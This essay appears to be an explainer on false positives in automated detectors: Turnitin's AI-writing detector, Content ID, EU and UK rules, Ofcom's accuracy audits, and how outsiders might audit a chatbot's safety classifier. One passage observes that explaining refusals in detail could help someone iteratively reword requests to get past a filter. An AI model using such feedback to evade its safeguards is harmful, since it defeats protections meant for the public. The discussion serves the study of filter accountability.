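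In April 2023 Turnitin added a detector for text written by AI. It splits an essay into overlapping segments, scores the sentences and reports the percentage of the text that it classifies as AI-written. It cannot identify a matching source, because a language model can write a new essay for every student. A student who worked without AI can offer drafts or the document's editing history as evidence, but not everyone keeps them.

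Turnitin has said that its AI writing detector has a false positive rate below 1 per cent for documents in which it finds more than 20 per cent AI writing. The company later stopped showing exact scores below 20 per cent because they were less reliable. Vanderbilt University switched the detector off in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in the previous year and calculated that a 1 per cent error rate would have wrongly labelled about 750 of them.

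Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and the detector flags all 100 along with 1 per cent of the other 900. Nine of the 109 flagged essays are then the students' own work. The detector gives only a percentage for each essay, so a teacher has no way to pick out those nine. If the flags were similarity matches, the teacher could open the sources and clear the nine essays.

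Operators of matching systems do not always let people see the evidence for a match. The researchers who audited Content ID could read the title and artist attached to a claim but could not listen to the reference recording. A platform can't send an accused user a known child abuse image for comparison, but an authorised analyst can make that comparison and discover that the software was wrong.

The operator of a classifier could likewise name the rule behind a refusal and point to the passage with the highest score. A toxicologist could then explain that the passage comes from a safety manual. But the same details would show someone trying to get past the filter whether each new wording had come closer. Naming the song in a Content ID claim carries less of this risk, because the uploader usually knows which song is in the video.

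### What the law requires of upload filters

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they meet certain conditions, which include making "best efforts" to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. The article also forbids platforms to block lawful uploads, and it explicitly protects quotation, criticism, parody and pastiche. Platforms must offer a fast complaints procedure in which a person reviews any decision to block, and rightsholders must justify their blocking requests.

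Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the filtering duty, arguing that it threatened free expression. In April 2022 (case C-401/19), the court accepted that the largest platforms could not meet the duty without automatic filters, and that such filters restrict what people can say. It upheld the duty because the law included safeguards. The court held that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression, and that the law can't require a platform to block an upload if the platform would need to make its own legal assessment to find the upload unlawful.

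Under this test, a platform could automatically block a complete copy of a new film but should not automatically block a lecture that plays parts of two songs to compare them. The court did not set a maximum error rate, so there is still much room to dispute what "adequately" means.

The EU's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, covers more than copyright. Companies that use software to moderate content must publish indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. If a hosting service removes a post, it must tell the user why and whether software was involved. Online platforms must let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision, and they can't rely on software alone to decide the complaints. A user who still disagrees can take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. The act exempts small companies from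 many of these duties.

Most of these rights do not extend to an answer that a chatbot shows to one person:

| Rule | What it provides | Does it cover a chatbot's private answer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU copyright directive, Article 17 | Complaints with human review | No. It covers platforms that give the public access to users' uploads |
| Digital Services Act, complaints | An internal appeal and an outside body | No. It covers platforms that spread users' material to the public |
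| Digital Services Act, error reporting | Published indicators of accuracy | Probably not. It concerns the moderation of material that users supply |
| UK Online Safety Act, orders to use detection software | Minimum standards of accuracy | Only if the service also shares users' content or works as a search engine |

The third row would come closer to covering a filter on the user's request, because the user supplies the request. It would still depend on whether the chatbot counts as one of the intermediary services the act regulates. The entry for Britain follows the definitions in Ofcom's *Regulatory Framework, Impact Assessment & Glossary* (2026).

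The operator of a chatbot that searches the web may have further duties. If EU regulators class the chatbot as a very large search engine, the operator has to commission an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. But these duties would not give a user the right to have a particular refusal reviewed. The EU's code of practice for AI developers lets rightsholders complain to a developer but provides no equivalent procedure for a critic whose quotation the filter removed.

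### What chatbot users have instead

In 2026, users of generative models mostly depend on whatever recourse each company chooses to offer. The minimum is a refusal message. It helps only if it shows whether a classifier blocked the request or the model declined it, because rephrasing the request may change one outcome and not the other. Users can't contest blocks they don't know about, such as those from the hidden safeguards in the first version of Claude Fable 5.

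Switching to another model helps the user more. When Fable passes a flagged request to a weaker model, a wrong flag means the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. As with revenue claims on YouTube, this probably also reduces the number of recorded complaints, because a user who gets a passable answer has little reason to complain. A company could therefore make its filter much less accurate without hearing about it.

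Many chatbots have a button for reporting a bad answer. Pressing it sends feedback but usually does not open a case that somebody has to decide. The operator can ignore the report without losing anything, whereas a YouTube claimant who ignores a dispute for 30 days loses the claim.

Verified access should prevent many disputes between users and Anthropic over refusals. An organisation that applies for Mythos, the version for biomedical and cybersecurity research, tells Anthropic who is asking and why, which a classifier can't find in the text. This does little for a student, an amateur or a parent with one alarming question about a medicine. Limited access to Content ID had a similar drawback for small labels, and it did not keep MediaMuv out.

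Anthropic's published figures on Fable's blocks cover how often the classifiers step in and how much later versions reduced this, but not how many users asked for a correction or received one. YouTube's dispute figures underestimate its errors, but they at least include millions of reversed decisions.

### Why Ofcom trusts some detectors more than others

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has had to decide how far platforms should rely on each technology, which it does mainly through codes of practice. Ofcom treats companies that follow the codes as complying with their legal duties, though companies may meet those duties in other ways.

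| Technology | Material | Ofcom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Known child abuse images | In the codes since March 2025, extended to more services in November 2026 |
| Hash matching | Intimate images shared without consent | Recommended in May 2026 |
| Hash matching | Terrorist material | Recommended in November 2026 |
| Tools that find new material | Child abuse images nobody has identified before | Recommended in November 2026 |
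| Automatic detection | Fraud | Proposed in June 2025, dropped in November 2026 |

Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) sets out the decision on intimate images, and Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) sets out most of the November decisions. The recommendation on new abuse images applies to large platforms and covers only what users share publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

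Ofcom acted because of the growing amount of abuse material that AI makes possible, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children*. That growth is a sensible reason to want another tool, since hash lists can't keep up with new pictures, but it doesn't show that the tool is accurate. On accuracy, Martin reports that Ofcom had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images. Ofcom dropped the fraud proposal for now and will consult on other harms in spring 2027.

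The distinction between abuse images and fraud is reasonable. A reviewer can usually recognise an abuse image from the picture itself, although the case of the father whose medical photographs Google reported was an exception. An investment advertisement may look the same whether or not the seller intends to deliver anything. Many requests to a chatbot about pathogens or software flaws are more like the advertisement, because the harm depends on what the person plans to do.

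Even hash matching met objections. Baker (2026), posting on the server of the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, warned that the rule on terrorist material would apply to many small file-sharing services. He expects many of them to block British users, pay for the technology or ignore the fines. He objects to the cost, so his complaint would stand even if the matching were perfect.

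In *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (SCL, 2025), the lawyer Graham Smith raises a more basic problem with that year's proposals. Platforms would decide how accurate a detector had to be, how many false positives to accept and what share of flags a person should review. Ofcom listed factors for them to consider but set no numbers, and it conceded that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. Smith doubts that a user could predict whether a post would stay up, or that a court could judge whether the interference with free expression was proportionate. He also points out that some of the second-stage review could be automated.

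For example, two platforms might each receive a million harmless pictures a day. One sets its threshold so that the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them, or 1,000 a day. The other allows only one in 100,000, or 10 a day. Both could say that they had weighed the listed factors.

A single legal limit on the false positive rate would not solve this, though, because the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common the targeted material is. Ofcom's draft listed that share, the false discovery rate, among the factors to consider. Users would learn more from a rule requiring platforms to publish it, along with the number of flags their reviewers had checked, than from a fixed limit or a list of factors. The published figures would still not cover material the software missed.

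Smith acknowledges that Ofcom is in a difficult position. It must avoid dictating the technology in detail while keeping the effects predictable, and he suspects that the law may make this impossible.

### An audit that tests nothing

Ofcom can go further and order a particular company to use detection software for terrorist or child abuse material. For child abuse material, the order can cover private messages. The software must first meet minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom's *Technology notices consultation* of December 2024 proposed an audit of the developer's evidence, possibly followed by independent performance tests.

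In May 2026 Ofcom advised the government to require only the audit. It rejected mandatory independent testing for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The government published the final standards as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. By mid-November Ofcom had not announced that any tool had passed.

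Under the scoring system in Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), developers answer questions on 16 objectives, grouped into four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. An assessor gives each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, or no points. The points for each objective and each principle then become a score out of 100.

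To pass, a product needs at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective and 60 for each principle. It also needs an overall score of at least 60, in which the first three principles count for 30 per cent each and maintainability for 10. The overall requirement has no effect, because a weighted average of four scores that are all at least 60 can't be below 60.

The draft awards points for good evidence rather than for a low error rate in itself. A developer must report the false positive rate and show that the results make the product suitable for its intended use, but the draft sets no maximum rate. Two products could therefore both get full marks for performance metrics even if one wrongly flagged a hundred times as many harmless pictures as the other, provided the assessor accepted that each was suitable for its intended use.

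One fairness objective requires that Ofcom and the companies likely to use the product can sufficiently understand the reasons for its decisions. The objective does not require this for the people whose pictures the product flags. If it had five questions, a developer could reach the pass mark of 40 by answering two excellently and leaving the other three blank, though the developer would need better marks on the other fairness objectives.

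Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) records that several organisations wanted stricter comparisons between products. The National Crime Agency suggested testing products on the same data, with a stated ratio of illegal to harmless material. Videntifier, which sells hash-matching software, proposed a standard test database for that technology. Ofcom replied that even if it named the data, it could not easily tell whether developers had run the tests honestly or used extra processing to improve the results.

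That is a good argument against letting developers test themselves on shared data, but it applies at least as strongly to the audit, in which developers both choose the data and run the tests. In the face study, NeuralHash produced no collisions on photographs without people, so a developer who tested it only on those could truthfully report zero errors. An alert assessor might notice, because the audit includes an objective on whether the test data are representative, but an independent test would settle the question directly.

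Hash-matching products also have to go through the audit. Cyacomb, another software company, argued that Ofcom might be able to accredit hash matching in general. Ofcom insisted on assessing each product, because the purpose is to check what its developer has done to make it accurate. The social network X wanted products evaluated on its own service. Ofcom answered that when it accredits a product, it won't know which service might have to use it, and that it would consider compatibility tests before issuing an order. An accredited product could therefore reach that stage without anyone outside the company that developed it having measured its errors on real traffic.

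### Could outsiders audit a chatbot's classifier?

The researchers who audited Content ID needed only YouTube accounts and music whose legal status they could establish. Outsiders could copy part of this method for a chatbot, for example by submitting thousands of questions from school chemistry books and counting how often they trigger the classifier.

The books would serve the same purpose as the free licences in the Content ID audit, because almost everyone would agree that their contents are harmless. The researchers would need to see when a classifier had acted, so that they didn't count the model's own refusals. They could do this with Fable, because its switch to another model is visible. They would also need the company's permission, since it might otherwise treat thousands of suspicious questions as an attack and close their account.

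The number of questions a test needs depends on how often the classifier refuses questions on that subject. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, 10,000 questions would produce about five refusals, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.12 per cent. Measuring the rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 190,000 questions. If the classifier refused 1 per cent of toxicology questions, 10,000 would give the same precision. Outsiders could therefore learn most by testing difficult subjects, just as testing old classical music revealed a great deal in the Content ID audit.

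The result would soon be out of date. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5's biology classifier within three months of the model's launch. Researchers would need continued access to the old version or a way to repeat the test after each change.

Misses are much harder to audit from outside. Researchers would have to obtain dangerous answers, store them and show them to experts. For child abuse images, the law prevents most people from handling the test material, and the National Crime Agency asked Ofcom who could legally supply, check and store it. A government laboratory or another authorised body could do this work and publish only the miss rates. The public would have to trust that body, but it would have less reason than the developer to report a flattering number.

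The mix of harmless and forbidden answers in a test set also matters, again because of the base rate. When half the answers in a test set are forbidden, a much smaller share of a classifier's flags will be wrong than in real use, where forbidden answers are rare. When Ofcom considered independent tests, it noted that the data should ideally reflect how much ordinary material is harmless. Only the operator has the traffic needed to estimate that share, so an outside auditor would need a random sample of that traffic, with the users' identities removed.

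Someone would then have to decide which answers are forbidden. Google told Ofcom that companies and countries define terrorist and child abuse material differently. Another respondent gave the example of a classifier for sexual extortion that labels a request for abuse images "benign". The label is correct if the classifier only has to find extortion, but badly wrong if it is meant to protect children. An auditor could first check the classifier against the developer's written rules to see whether it does what the developer intended. People outside the company would then have to judge whether the rules forbid too much.

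Even when the rules are agreed, the auditor should report disagreement between reviewers. Three toxicologists might independently read 1,000 blocked answers and all call 700 of them harmless and 200 forbidden, but split over the other 100. The false discovery rate would then lie between 70 and 80 per cent, depending on who decides those cases. Publishing that range, with examples of the disputed answers that are safe to release, would give users something specific to argue about.
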